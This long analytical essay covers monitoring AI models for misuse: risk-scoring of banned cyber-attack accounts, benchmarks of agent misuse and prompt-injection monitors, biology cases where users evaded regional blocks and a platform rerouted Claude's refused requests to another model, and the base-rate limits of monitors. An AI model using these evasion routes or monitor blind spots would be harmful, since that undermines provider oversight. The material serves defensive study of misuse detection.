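Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply the parts, so a zero in any of them makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues add the parts instead, so that an account can still stand out when one is missing. Their example is an inexperienced user who accidentally produces a working exploit that could spread by itself. That user has no harmful intent, but the episode deserves attention.

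This is a sensible way to rank cases for investigators. But a high score is weak evidence of bad intent, because an account with no points for threat could in principle reach 65, well above the banned accounts' average of 46.8. A penetration tester who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to exploit a client's live system could collect many of those points, since agentic tools rate highly for vulnerability and the classifiers would flag the exploit.

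Guru and colleagues' main finding is that several traditional signs of a dangerous attacker predict little. Technical skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The number of different techniques an account used had a correlation of 0.27 with the score. Squaring these figures shows that each factor accounts for only about 7% or 8% of the variation. The choice of interface made no measurable difference, and 80% of the accounts used Claude Code.

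AI also seems to have weakened the connection between users' skill and the number of techniques they use. The least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). The espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 used 30 techniques and received the maximum score of 100, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

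Work inside a compromised network was more strongly linked to risk. Fifty-four accounts, or 6.5%, used Claude for lateral movement, moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network. Their average score was 56.4, and Guru and colleagues found no other technique that predicted risk nearly as well. Some techniques, including stealing stored credentials and installing hidden access on web servers, appeared three to five times as often in the highest-risk accounts as in the whole sample. Writing malware was too common to help predict risk, since about two thirds of the accounts did it.

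Part of the link between these activities and high risk scores may come from how the score is calculated. Guru and colleagues say that lateral movement and credential theft carry the highest risk weight per user in their scoring, so accounts that did these things would tend to score higher. The signal is also already fading, because lower-risk users are moving towards the same activities. Anthropic expects a more durable sign to be the software that attackers build so that a model can carry out the stages of an attack with little human help.

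Security firms also build that kind of software, such as Gray Swan's Shade. The espionage group ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, a version of Linux made for penetration testing, and connected it to open-source penetration testing tools.

The bigger limitation is that Anthropic had banned all 832 accounts. The study compares more dangerous attackers with less dangerous ones and includes no group of researchers, so it gives no false positive rate for any signal. Lateral movement appeared in 6.5% of the banned accounts. If it appeared in the same share of penetration testers' accounts, its likelihood ratio would be 1, and it wouldn't help tell the two groups apart. If it appeared in 13% of them, the ratio would be one half, and lateral movement would be weak evidence that a user was a penetration tester. A rate that high is quite possible, since moving through a network is a standard part of the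 job. Anthropic could measure this rate by scoring the accounts of professionals it has approved through its Cyber Verification Program.

### Monitoring a whole conversation

The benefit of seeing earlier messages is easier to measure within a single conversation. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of AI agents at work in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (October 2026). In one part of the benchmark, users pursue a harmful goal over a series of requests. In the other, the user is innocent, but material that the agent reads contains a malicious instruction (prompt injection). Both parts include harmless transcripts for comparison.

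Monitors that judged the agent's actions in light of the conversation so far scored about 0.95 on the first part and 0.99 on the second. The score is the probability that a monitor rates a random harmful transcript as more suspicious than a random harmless one.

History improved detection. With a false positive rate of at most 10%, a monitor using Google's Gemma 4 detected 78% of the harmful multi-request transcripts when given only the current message and 94% when given everything up to that point, which removed almost three quarters of the misses.

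The monitors' timing was much worse. Pramod and colleagues also checked whether the first flag came after the agent's first harmful commitment but before it carried out the user's goal. On the multi-request transcripts, the first flag from monitors that judged actions fell in that window in only 33% to 50% of cases. Misuse spread over many requests is harder to catch at the right time than misuse in a single request.

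Nearly all of the mistimed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early flag on a harmful transcript still counts as a success in the overall scores. But attackers and researchers look most alike during preparation, so a monitor that flags it would probably flag many researchers too. The benchmark can't confirm this, because its harmless transcripts are ordinary counterparts to the harmful tasks rather than examples of security or safety research.

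The researchers also built 1,644 transcripts in which the agent refuses the harmful request. Even when the agent refused at the first harmful step, the monitors that judged actions flagged between 28% and 48% of these transcripts on most models. This matters for model testers because most of their attempts fail. In the Iris study, more than nine in ten of Shade's attacks on Beam failed. If each flagged refusal raises an account's score, a tester's record gets worse even though the safeguards worked. Ignoring refusals altogether would also be a mistake, because an attacker's failed attempts are evidence of what the attacker wants.

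The user is the victim of a prompt injection, so it may be correct to flag the conversation but would be unjust to penalize the account. An account-level system needs to record both the harmful instruction and who introduced it.

These results probably overstate how well the monitors would work in practice. One AI model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated all their tools, and no attackers in the transcripts adapt to the monitor. A 10% false positive rate would also be far too high for most providers, given that the Gemini monitors flagged less than 1% of ordinary coding requests.

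The project is itself research that resembles misuse. Pramod and colleagues, who work at the University of Oxford, ran some of their monitors on two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. To do this, they sent both companies large numbers of harmful transcripts in a fixed format. They say they complied with the providers' terms.

### Five biology cases

Anthropic's report on the life scientists it cut off in 2026 is the most detailed public record of a company combining content with account information. It describes five cases but withholds the names of the institutions and countries.

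| Research | What the classifier did | Affiliation | Access route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant application on chikungunya virus | Blocked the requests | Work planned at a military research institute | A reseller's platform that hid the users' region |
| Experiments on avian influenza | Kept the work off the stronger models | A credible research institution | A rented US server and an anonymous email address |
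| Grant application on orthopoxviruses | Did not block it | A state-associated laboratory | A reseller's account shared by more than a dozen customers |
| Catalogue and design of venom peptides | Let most of it through | A state-supported programme | Evaded the regional block |
| Computer redesign of toxins | Let most of it through | A national research programme | Used from an unsupported region |

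In the first case, the classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research, which genetically alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. Anthropic investigated further because the application named civilian researchers but placed the work at a military institute.

The investigation then traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists at civilian and military institutions in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform sent its traffic through the United States and used a service with zero data retention, which hid the content. Its developers also built a way to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

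All of this is evidence that the scientists were concealing something, but it is less clear what. The developers presented the rerouting to Claude as a remedy for excessive refusals, which could be a cover story or how a frustrated virologist might honestly describe it.

The influenza researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The classifiers blocked the subject on stronger models, so the researcher used two of Anthropic's weakest. Anthropic judged that these models gave mainly clerical help. The account's history showed a sustained research programme, whereas a single message might have looked like a passing question. It also showed a plausible scientific purpose, since knowing how the virus adapts to mammals could help identify a dangerous natural strain early.

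The orthopoxvirus case also shows that one account's history may come from more than one person. The reseller's customers had no connection with one another and together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them, a scientist, spent about an hour on the grant application. Anthropic traced logins to network proxies shared with a group of accounts it had already banned, but that link provided evidence about the reseller and almost none about the scientist. The classifier let the application through because the proposed work was explicitly about weakening a virus.

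In the last two cases, the classifier mostly did not intervene, by design. Anthropic had built it to keep novices from making known biological weapons, while these researchers were designing new compounds with mainly medical aims. The concern came from context. The venom project included compounds related to toxins under export controls, and the toxin researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of certain agents vague in progress reports. Vague descriptions can hide a weapon, but scientists also use them to protect unpublished work.

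### Why Anthropic banned the scientists

Anthropic banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for using Claude from unsupported regions. It says all five cases involved evading its regional controls and trying to obscure the purpose of the research. A company can establish a breach of its regional rules from its own records without deciding what anyone intended.

Anthropic explicitly does not claim that the scientists meant harm. It calls them working scientists and warns that identifying them could expose them to harm. The same knowledge can help make a vaccine or a weapon, and Anthropic points out that even the researchers may not know which their work is for. The Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Knowing exactly what most of them intended would not have exposed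 the programme.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company did not know whether the chikungunya research "was meant to be weaponised", but he still considered gain-of-function work at a military institution concerning. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Anthropic chose caution because missing a real weapons effort could have severe consequences.

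Outside experts disagree about what the cases show. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence who reviewed the report before publication, told Volz that they were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. That goes further than Anthropic's account. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that nobody should infer a secret weapons programme from these cases alone. He noted that the pathogens are current threats to public health and that the US military also funds infectious disease research to protect its troops.

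Koblentz accepts that evading access controls can indicate secrecy, and that secrecy can indicate a weapons programme, but he cautions that scientists may also just want the best tools for their careers. The published evidence seems to support his caution better. Anyone in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude has to get around the block to use it, whether their work is sinister or routine. Among scientists in those countries who use Claude, evasion therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1. It shows that they broke Anthropic's rules but gives very little evidence of why they did.

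A wider search supports this. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science and some had notable dual-use potential, though Anthropic doesn't give the number in either group. A monitor that treated such an affiliation as proof of dangerous research would have been wrong about most of these efforts.

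Anthropic concludes that classifiers alone cannot determine a user's intent in highly technical dual-use fields, so they cannot both allow beneficial work and prevent harmful work. It wants to add information about accounts and institutions, retain enough data to detect misuse, and offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has vetted. The five cases support its conclusion about classifiers better than they support its proposed additions. Anthropic learned from account information where the users were, how they got access and sometimes who employed them, but it still could not tell what they intended.

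Koblentz would want to see the researcher's publication record, the institution's affiliations and funding, and evidence that the country has an active weapons programme before judging whether a project belonged to one. An AI company might find the information about the researcher and institution in public records or ask an applicant for it. Intelligence agencies are usually the ones who assess whether a country has an active programme.

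## What the detection of malicious insiders achieved

Employers who look for spies and thieves among their own staff already have much of the information that Koblentz wanted about the life scientists. They know each person's name, job and colleagues, and they can ask a manager what someone was working on. They still find it hard to detect insider threats, meaning people who misuse access that their employer gave them, for example by copying confidential files before leaving for a competitor. Any trace of an outside hacker in the network is suspicious, but an insider has a valid login and spends most of the day on ordinary work, and honest colleagues may do everything that the theft requires. An attacker with a paid AI account also has valid access and sends many of the same requests as legitimate customers. This makes insider threat detection the closest older parallel to abuse monitoring,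 and researchers have been testing detectors for at least 25 years.

### How behavioural detection works

Some detectors look for known attack patterns. Anomaly detectors learn what is normal and flag departures from it, which can reveal methods nobody has seen before. They record measurements of each person's activity, such as how many files they copied to removable drives in a day, and compare each measurement with a baseline. The baseline may be the same person's other days or the activity of a peer group, such as everyone in the same role. The detectors then combine the deviations into a score, and analysts investigate the highest scores first.

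Whether an employee looks suspicious can depend on the baseline used. Suppose she copies 400 files to a USB drive, more than on 99% of her other days. If she has just joined a team that makes weekly backups, 400 files may be average for her peers.

Newer detectors use language models. Developers write each day of activity as text and train a model on the records of employees with no known misuse. The anomaly score is then how badly the model predicts a new day's record:

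s = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

where pₜ is the probability that the model gave to the t-th token after reading the ones before it. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, points out that a high score can have several causes. The day may be unusual for that worker, the record may contain details that are hard to predict, or the worker may simply differ from the people whose records trained the model. A high score is therefore not evidence of misconduct.

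### Impostors at the keyboard

An early test was of detecting masqueraders, people who use someone else's account. Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001), in *Computer Intrusion*, recorded 15,000 typed commands from each of about 70 users of the UNIX operating system. They chose 50 users as targets and used the other 20 as impostors. Each target's first 5,000 commands were free of impostors and served as a profile of that user. They then inserted stretches of the impostors' commands at random points in the rest. The people running the detectors did not know how many impostors there were or where they appeared.

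The detectors classified blocks of 100 commands. A false alarm is a flagged block typed by the account's owner, and a miss is an unflagged block typed by an impostor.

| Method | What it compares with the user's history | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | Commands new to this user, weighted by how few others use them | 1.4% | 60.6% |
| IPAM | How often it can predict the next command | 2.7% | 58.9% |
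| Hybrid Markov | Longer sequences of commands | 3.2% | 50.7% |
| Sequence-Match | Runs of ten commands | 3.7% | 63.2% |
| Compression | How well old and new commands compress together | 5.0% | 65.8% |
| Bayes Markov | Each step from one command to the next | 6.7% | 30.7% |

Schonlau and colleagues aimed for a false alarm rate of 1% with four of the methods, but none achieved it. With thresholds adjusted afterwards, the best methods missed about 70% of impostor blocks at a 1% false alarm rate and about 30% at 5%. They concluded that none of the methods could sensibly be used alone to detect intruders.

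The test was deliberately hard. The impostors were ordinary users doing ordinary work, whereas a real intruder might do something stranger. The detectors also had only the names of the commands, because the researchers had left out the rest for privacy reasons. The uniqueness method still did fairly well, flagging 39.4% of impostor blocks and 1.4% of the owners' blocks, a likelihood ratio of about 28.

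False alarms in the experiment often came in long runs, so a legitimate user who triggered one alarm was likely to trigger more. A system that treats each flag as independent evidence would quickly build a strong case against that user. To keep impostors' commands out of users' profiles, the experimenters did not update the profiles with activity that looked suspicious. For the compression method in particular, this gradually lowered the alarm threshold until normal variation began to look like an intrusion. An AI provider that excluded flagged activity from an account's baseline could have the same problem, because a researcher's new line of work would never come to count as normal.

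### Planted insiders in a real company

*Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) reported a much larger test. It used monitoring data from about 5,500 employees of an unnamed organisation, who produced roughly 5.5 million records a day. A separate red team wrote scenarios based on real insider cases and added the malicious actions to the records of suitable employees. In the main scenario, three colleagues conspired over email and instant messages to steal intellectual property and start their own company. The planted insiders made up about 0.2% of users, and their malicious days about 0.08% of all user-days (one employee's activity on one day).

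Senator and colleagues ran 484 experiments on two months of data. One of their best detectors, RPAD, makes artificial records by randomly mixing values from real ones, then learns to tell the two apart. It treats a real record as anomalous if it contains combinations of values that are rare in real records. RPAD worked best when it compared each day with the same employee's other days. The next table compares this version with a detector designed for one kind of crime, in which a leader recruits colleagues to steal files. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random malicious user-day above a random normal one.

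| Detector and month | AUC | Malicious days in the top 50 | In the top 500 | In the top 5,000 | Total planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPAD, September | 0.970 | 2 | 3 | 72 | 98 |
| RPAD, October | 0.979 | 2 | 5 | 37 | 44 |
| Leader scenario, September | 0.806 | 9 | 43 | 48 | 98 |
| Leader scenario, October | 0.789 | 6 | 12 | 15 | 44 |

Despite an AUC of 0.979, only two of the 50 highest-ranked days in October were malicious. Malicious days were so rare that a small share of the normal days was enough to fill the top of the list. The scenario detector had a much lower AUC but put more malicious days near the top, because it ignored everything that did not fit its pattern, including 33 of the malicious days in September. For a team that can investigate only a few cases, looking for a specific kind of crime may be more useful than a good general measure of unusual behavior.

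Combining methods also helped. In October, each of the six planted insiders ranked in the top 3% of employees under at least one algorithm. The top two insiders were 30th and 31st, and an investigator who started with them could probably have found their accomplices from their messages. The researchers still said the system was not yet ready for deployment. They noted that telling insiders from honest staff often takes information that computer logs lack, such as personnel records, project assignments and working hours.

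Several of the same researchers later tested a combination of detectors on eight months of real activity. Young, Memory and colleagues report in *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios* that the combination found many kinds of planted insider that its developers had not anticipated.

### Simulated employees

Most companies will not share records like these, so much of the field uses synthetic datasets from CERT, a security research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The most common version, r4.2, simulates 1,000 employees from January 2010 to June 2011. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), it contains about 32.8 million activities, including 7,316 abnormal ones (about one in 4,500) that experts added for 70 employees.

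Recent results on r4.2 look much better than the older ones. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) started with a rule-based detector that found every malicious insider but produced about 80 false positives a day. A second version, which checks alerts against evidence from other logs, cut this to about six a day. The reported precision and detection rates imply that the first version flagged about 145 honest employees along with the 70 insiders, while the second flagged about 42 honest employees and 57 insiders. More than 40% of the people the second version flagged were innocent, even though the simulated company was small and had an unusually high proportion of malicious insiders.

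Angdembay's work suggests that some detectors partly learn who people are instead of what they do. The records in r4.2 include each employee's activity, place in the organisation and simulated personality. The detector had an AUC of 0.663 when its anomaly score covered all of these, and 0.843 when the score covered only how well the model predicted the activity. A score based on the personal details alone had an AUC of 0.464, slightly worse than guessing. The usual way of testing detectors can hide this problem, because 99.53% of the comparisons behind the AUC were between days of different people, whereas an analyst investigating one employee needs to know whether that person's behaviour has changed.

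Angdembay also examined five internal features that were meant to explain why a detector flagged certain days. On new data, they were active on only 14 of 73 malicious days, and those 14 days all belonged to two people. An analyst might therefore take a feature for a general sign of insider crime when it mostly describes those two people.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Governments have also tried to find malicious insiders by testing people directly. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence on polygraphs, which record bodily responses such as heart rate while an examiner asks questions. The Council assessed their use for screening staff at the Department of Energy's laboratories, where spies are presumably very rare. It calculated the results if 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, took a test more accurate than the evidence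 supports.

| Setting of the test | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail | Loyal employees who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

With the first setting, the laboratories would have to investigate 200 loyal employees for every spy who failed the test. With the second, the test would classify more than 99.5% of people correctly, but eight of the ten spies would keep their jobs. The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for screening staff. The first setting fails 80% of spies and 16% of loyal employees, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 5, about the same as the Iris probe achieved on Gray Swan's sessions.

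Polygraphs and AI monitors also share a more basic weakness. Both measure something that often accompanies wrongdoing but has other causes. Fear of being caught changes a liar's heart rate, but anxiety about the test can do the same to an honest person. Some of the errors therefore come from what the instrument measures, and the Council expected better technique to improve accuracy only modestly. It also worried that spies would have the motivation and resources to learn to beat the test.

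The Council compared polygraph screening with medical screening, where doctors sometimes use an imperfect test on many people because a more accurate one can then check the positive results. The polygraph has no such second test. The Council therefore advised that, if agencies used the polygraph for screening at all, they should follow a failed test with a detailed investigation and not act against an employee on the test result alone. The same reasoning supports treating an AI monitor's flag as a reason to investigate further, but this only helps if the provider can then find better evidence.

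### What employers know about their staff

Employers can usually find that evidence much more easily than AI providers, which often know little more about an individual customer than an email address and a payment method.

| What an investigator needs | Employer | AI provider with an individual customer |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name and personnel file | Often an email address and a payment method |
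| Job | Role, manager and current projects | What the user says |
| Peers | Colleagues in the same team or role | Accounts with similar activity |
| Normal behaviour | Often months or years of records | Only what the account has done so far |
| Permission for a risky task | The manager or security team can confirm it | The user or their client would have to confirm it |

AI providers lack real peer groups for their users, which is a serious problem. A bank can compare a penetration tester with the other penetration testers it employs. An AI provider could group accounts by what they do, but penetration testers and criminals would often end up in the same group. Comparing accounts within that group would make both the testers and many of the criminals look normal.

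Comparing an account with its own past assumes that the user behaved honestly for a while, as the employees in these studies did before they turned malicious. Someone who opens an AI account to attack a company may have no honest period, so the attack becomes the baseline. A security researcher who has asked about exploits every week for a year would look equally consistent. This method should work better for stolen accounts and API keys, where the thief's requests may differ sharply from the owner's. Even then, the owner must have regular habits. Schonlau and colleagues noted that unusual behaviour is easier to spot when users are alike, and almost half of the commands in their data were each used by only one person. The customers of a general-purpose AI model are probably far more varied.

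Business accounts are closer to the older setting of insider detection, especially under Anthropic's newer scheme, where the customer's own staff review the flags, but this does little to help independent researchers.

### Why researchers stand out

Safety researchers stand out from the whole customer base just as bug hunters do, and a detector that can't tell them from attackers can still have an excellent overall score. The invented platform from the start has 100 attackers, 200 researchers and 9,800 other legitimate users. Suppose an anomaly detector ranked the attackers and researchers at the top in random order, with everyone else below them. Its AUC for finding attackers among all legitimate users would be 0.99, higher than RPAD's. Yet two thirds of the top 300 accounts would belong to researchers, and the detector would do no better than chance at telling them from the attackers.

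Uber's monitoring of its employees' use of AI agents flagged the company's own security testers. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which covers more than 7,200 computers and over 10,000 sessions a day. It records the user's prompts and the agent's actions, and it can look up company policies and the source code of the agent's tools. Analysts who reviewed its alerts judged 34% to be real problems and 49% to be false positives. The remaining 17% correctly identified the activity, but the activity was not malicious. These alerts came mainly from Uber's own offensive security teams and from penetration tests.

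So even an employer's monitor flagged people whose job was to imitate attackers. The 17% may understate these testers' share of alerts for attack-like behaviour, because the most common real problem was exposed credentials, which employees had often shared by accident. Li and colleagues concluded that the system needs to take account of the type of user. Uber's analysts could still recognise this activity as legitimate when they reviewed it, but an AI provider that received the same alert about an unknown customer might have no way to do so.

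### What remains unproved

None of the insider studies measured how well a detector finds real malicious insiders. Schonlau and colleagues used ordinary users as impostors. Senator and colleagues studied real employees, but a red team planted the crimes. Planted crimes test a detector only on behaviour the red team thought of. For example, detectors that looked for unusual web browsing performed at about chance level in the corporate study, because the planted insiders did little of it. If the red team had written a different scenario, those detectors might have been among the best.

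The corporate study also treated all the original employee activity as innocent. That is reasonable when malicious insiders are rare, but if a detector had found a real thief, the study would have counted that as a false alarm.

The CERT data also contain little behavioural variety and no chat threads or code reviews like those in a modern workplace, as *OrgForge-IT* (2026) notes. For *Chimera* (2025), people familiar with insider threats in large companies consistently rated samples of the CERT data low for realism. Much of the text was meaningless combinations of words.

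Good results on these data may not carry over to real logs. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested the same detectors on both. On CERT r4.2, comparing people with their own history found 89% of the insiders but produced 291 false positives a day, while methods that combined several signals found about half, with 1.5 to 5.4 false positives a day. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a red team had attacked the network, the same methods found none of the attacks, even when allowed 100 false positives a day. A graph model that Canale added produced one correct alert. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the Los Alamos data came from one kind of log and had no tables linking accounts to people and devices. But many AI providers also lack that information about their customers.

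Real cases are scarce partly because organisations do not like to admit intrusions and partly because they never discover some of them. AI providers may have more cases to study. Anthropic alone had 832 banned accounts, though it has not published a comparison group of known researchers.

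## Base rates: how often a flag points to an attacker

A reviewer looking at a flagged account wants to know how likely it is to belong to an attacker. That probability is the monitor's precision, which is different from its detection rate, the share of attackers it flags. Precision depends heavily on how common attackers are among all the accounts monitored, which is why it was so low in the polygraph calculation, where only ten of 10,000 employees were spies.

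### Calculating precision

Suppose a platform has N accounts and a share π of them belong to attackers. A monitor with detection rate d and false positive rate f will flag N × π × d attackers and N × (1 − π) × f legitimate users. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels out:

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

If attackers are rare, 1 − π is close to 1, so precision is high only when f is much smaller than π × d. With one attacker per 1,000 accounts, a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 makes about half of the flags wrong, even if the monitor catches every attacker. Better detection helps little, because raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% adds only one correct flag for every nine. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% removes nine tenths of the wrong flags.

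Written as odds, the formula is the one from earlier sections:

odds that a flag is right = π / (1 − π) × d / f

where d / f is the flag's likelihood ratio.

Alfano and colleagues report that the Iris probe for cyber misuse, at its main threshold, flagged 94.1% of harmful conversations and 5.44% of benign ones. To show how much the base rate matters, the next table keeps those two rates fixed and changes only the share of conversations that are harmful.

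| Harmful share of all conversations | Precision |
|---|---|
| 45% (the test set) | 93% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.17% |

All the base rates except the first are assumptions, but misuse is surely much rarer on a real platform than in a test set built to study it. At a base rate of 0.1%, the probe's headline figures, 93.1% detection and a 5% limit on false positives, give almost the same precision, about 1.8%. However, the detection figure is based on chunks and the false positive limit on whole conversations.

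Precision also depends on who the legitimate users are. Iris flagged 0.56% of ordinary programmers' sessions. If all legitimate users were ordinary programmers, precision at a base rate of 0.1% would be about 14%. If all legitimate traffic looked like Gray Swan's agent sessions, precision would be less than 0.5%.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Computer security researchers ran into this problem in the 1990s. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) analyzes it for systems that search computer logs for signs of a break-in. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging a test result by the test's accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. In Axelsson's first example, a medical test is 99% accurate and one person in 10,000 has the disease, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance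 of being ill.

Axelsson imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write a million log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. If we group the records into events of ten, two of the site's 100,000 daily events are intrusions.

| Detection rate | False alarm rate per event | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
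| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% |

In the first row, the detector catches every intrusion and raises about one false alarm for every two correct ones. Missing 30% of the intrusions lowers precision by only nine percentage points. But a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, which sounds low, produces 100 false alarms for every two real ones. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than missed intrusions do.

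Axelsson expected staff to learn to ignore a system that was usually wrong, even if they had time to check every alarm. There were no experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on studies of control rooms in places such as power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most operators would lose trust in an alarm by the time half its warnings were false.

In a longer version of his paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson compared published test results for real detectors with a target of 70% detection at a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. The anomaly detectors he plotted from one study had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. A few other detectors came close, including the best system in a US military evaluation, a detector that looked for known attack patterns. He doubted these results would hold up in practice,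 partly because the harmless traffic in the military tests had probably varied too little to cause many false alarms. But he also stressed that nobody had proved detectors could not reach the target.

His arithmetic and his warning about test data with too little variety also apply to an AI company. His numbers don't, since they were guesses about a small office network. His model also divides people only into intruders and everyone else, which leaves out an important group, people whose honest work looks like an intrusion.

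### Precision in tests of AI monitors

Many tests of AI monitors contain far more misuse than any real platform would, so their precision figures can be very misleading. For this reason, Pramod and colleagues avoid the F1 score, a common measure that combines precision with the detection rate.

*Peak + Accumulation* (2026) describes a formula that scores suspicious phrases across a conversation. In testing, it caught 534 of 588 attacks and wrongly flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations, a false positive rate of 1.2%. Attacks therefore made up 81.5% of the flagged conversations, which the paper presents as evidence that the system is specific enough for production use. That percentage depends on how common attacks are, and they made up 5.5% of the test conversations. If they made up 0.1%, the same error rates would mean that only about 7% of flagged conversations were attacks. Some of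 the false positives were legitimate discussions of what AI systems can do, a normal topic for alignment researchers.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) adjusts its results for the base rate of attacks. One of its detectors has an AUC of 0.879. With a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, its precision (the share of flagged cases that are attacks) is 7.6% if 2% of all cases are attacks and 0.4% if 0.1% are. Precision also depends on the mix of harmless cases. At the 2% base rate, it is 11.7% when the harmless cases are all ordinary and 3.9% when they are all "hard negatives", which the detector flags more often. A provider whose legitimate users include many security professionals should expect precision closer to the lower figure.

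*PreAct-Bench* (2026) also reports precision at a more realistic base rate. Its 1,000 synthetic trajectories show agents working on tasks in fields such as law, politics and cybersecurity, some with a hidden unethical aim. The monitor sees only the steps before any openly unethical act and has to predict whether one is coming. The reported precision assumes that 8% of trajectories are unethical, and the last column of the table converts it to a base rate of 0.1%.

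| Model used as monitor | Unethical trajectories missed | Precision at 8% | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 30.8% | 100% | Unknown |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 26.8% | 89.2% | 9% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 62.1% | 89.6% | 9% |
| Gemma3-27B | 13.9% | 34.9% | 0.6% |

They considered a monitor informative if it missed at most 25% of unethical trajectories and had a precision of at least 70%. None of the models they evaluated met both conditions. Gemma3-27B missed the fewest unethical trajectories in this table, but nearly two thirds of its flags would be wrong even at the 8% base rate.

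GPT-5.4 had perfect precision because it raised no false alarms, but the benchmark has at most 1,000 harmless trajectories. A monitor with a true false positive rate of 0.3% would have at least a 5% chance of passing that test without an error, and at a base rate of 0.1% its precision would be about 19%. A test of this size can't establish that a monitor's false positive rate is low enough for its flags to be reliable when misuse is rare.

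The 8% figure is the approximate share of malicious queries in datasets of chatbot conversations. According to the paper, it is only a proxy, because it measures what users ask for and the benchmark is about what agents do. The results therefore shouldn't be taken as estimates for a company looking for malicious users. They do show that monitors that look strong at one base rate can become nearly useless at another.

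### Adding researchers as a third group

The numbers in this example are invented. A platform has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to attackers and 5,000 to researchers. Its monitor flags 90% of the attackers, 60% of the researchers and 0.1% of everyone else. Human reviewers then check each flagged account and uphold the flag for 95% of the attackers, 50% of the researchers and 1% of the others.

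| | Accounts | Flagged by the monitor | Upheld by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 1,000 | 900 | 855 |
| Researchers | 5,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Other users | 9,994,000 | 9,994 | about 100 |
| **Precision** | | 6.5% | 35% |
| **Researchers' share of wrong flags** | | 23% | 94% |

Review raises precision more than fivefold and loses only 45 of the attackers the monitor had caught. But nearly all the benefit goes to ordinary users, because a reviewer can quickly see that a flagged novelist or chemistry student is harmless. After review, an ordinary user has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of having a flag upheld, compared with 30% for a researcher.

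Researchers make up a minority of the users wrongly flagged at the monitor's first stage, but almost all of those still wrongly flagged after later stages. A provider that checked only its first-stage errors would mostly find ordinary users and might conclude that wrongly flagging researchers was a minor problem.

The gap between 60% and 0.1% is a guess, but a large gap is realistic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's classifiers flagged 1.5% of questions from a standard chemistry exam and 26% of those from a graduate-level one. Larger classifiers generally flagged fewer harmless questions at the same level of protection, so some of the gap comes from classifiers' limited ability to judge chemistry questions and should shrink as they improve.

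### How strong the evidence has to be

Once the ordinary users are out of the way, the provider has to separate 1,000 attackers from 5,000 researchers. Before any evidence, the odds that an account from this combined group belongs to an attacker are 1 to 5. For the provider to be right nine times in ten, the odds have to be 9 to 1, so the evidence needs a likelihood ratio of 45:

1/5 × 45 = 9

In the example, the monitor's ratio is 90% divided by 60%, or 1.5, and review's ratio is 95% divided by 50%, or 1.9. Multiplied together, they give 2.85, so the provider would need further independent evidence with a ratio of about 16.

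The ratios measured in earlier sections are also too low. The Gemini probe's ratio was about 14 when short attacks were compared with benign security requests. With five researchers for every attacker, about 73% of its flags would point to attackers. The Iris probe's ratio of about 5 on Gray Swan's sessions would make that share roughly 50%. Both comparisons favour the probes, because a labeller could recognise the benign requests as benign from the text.

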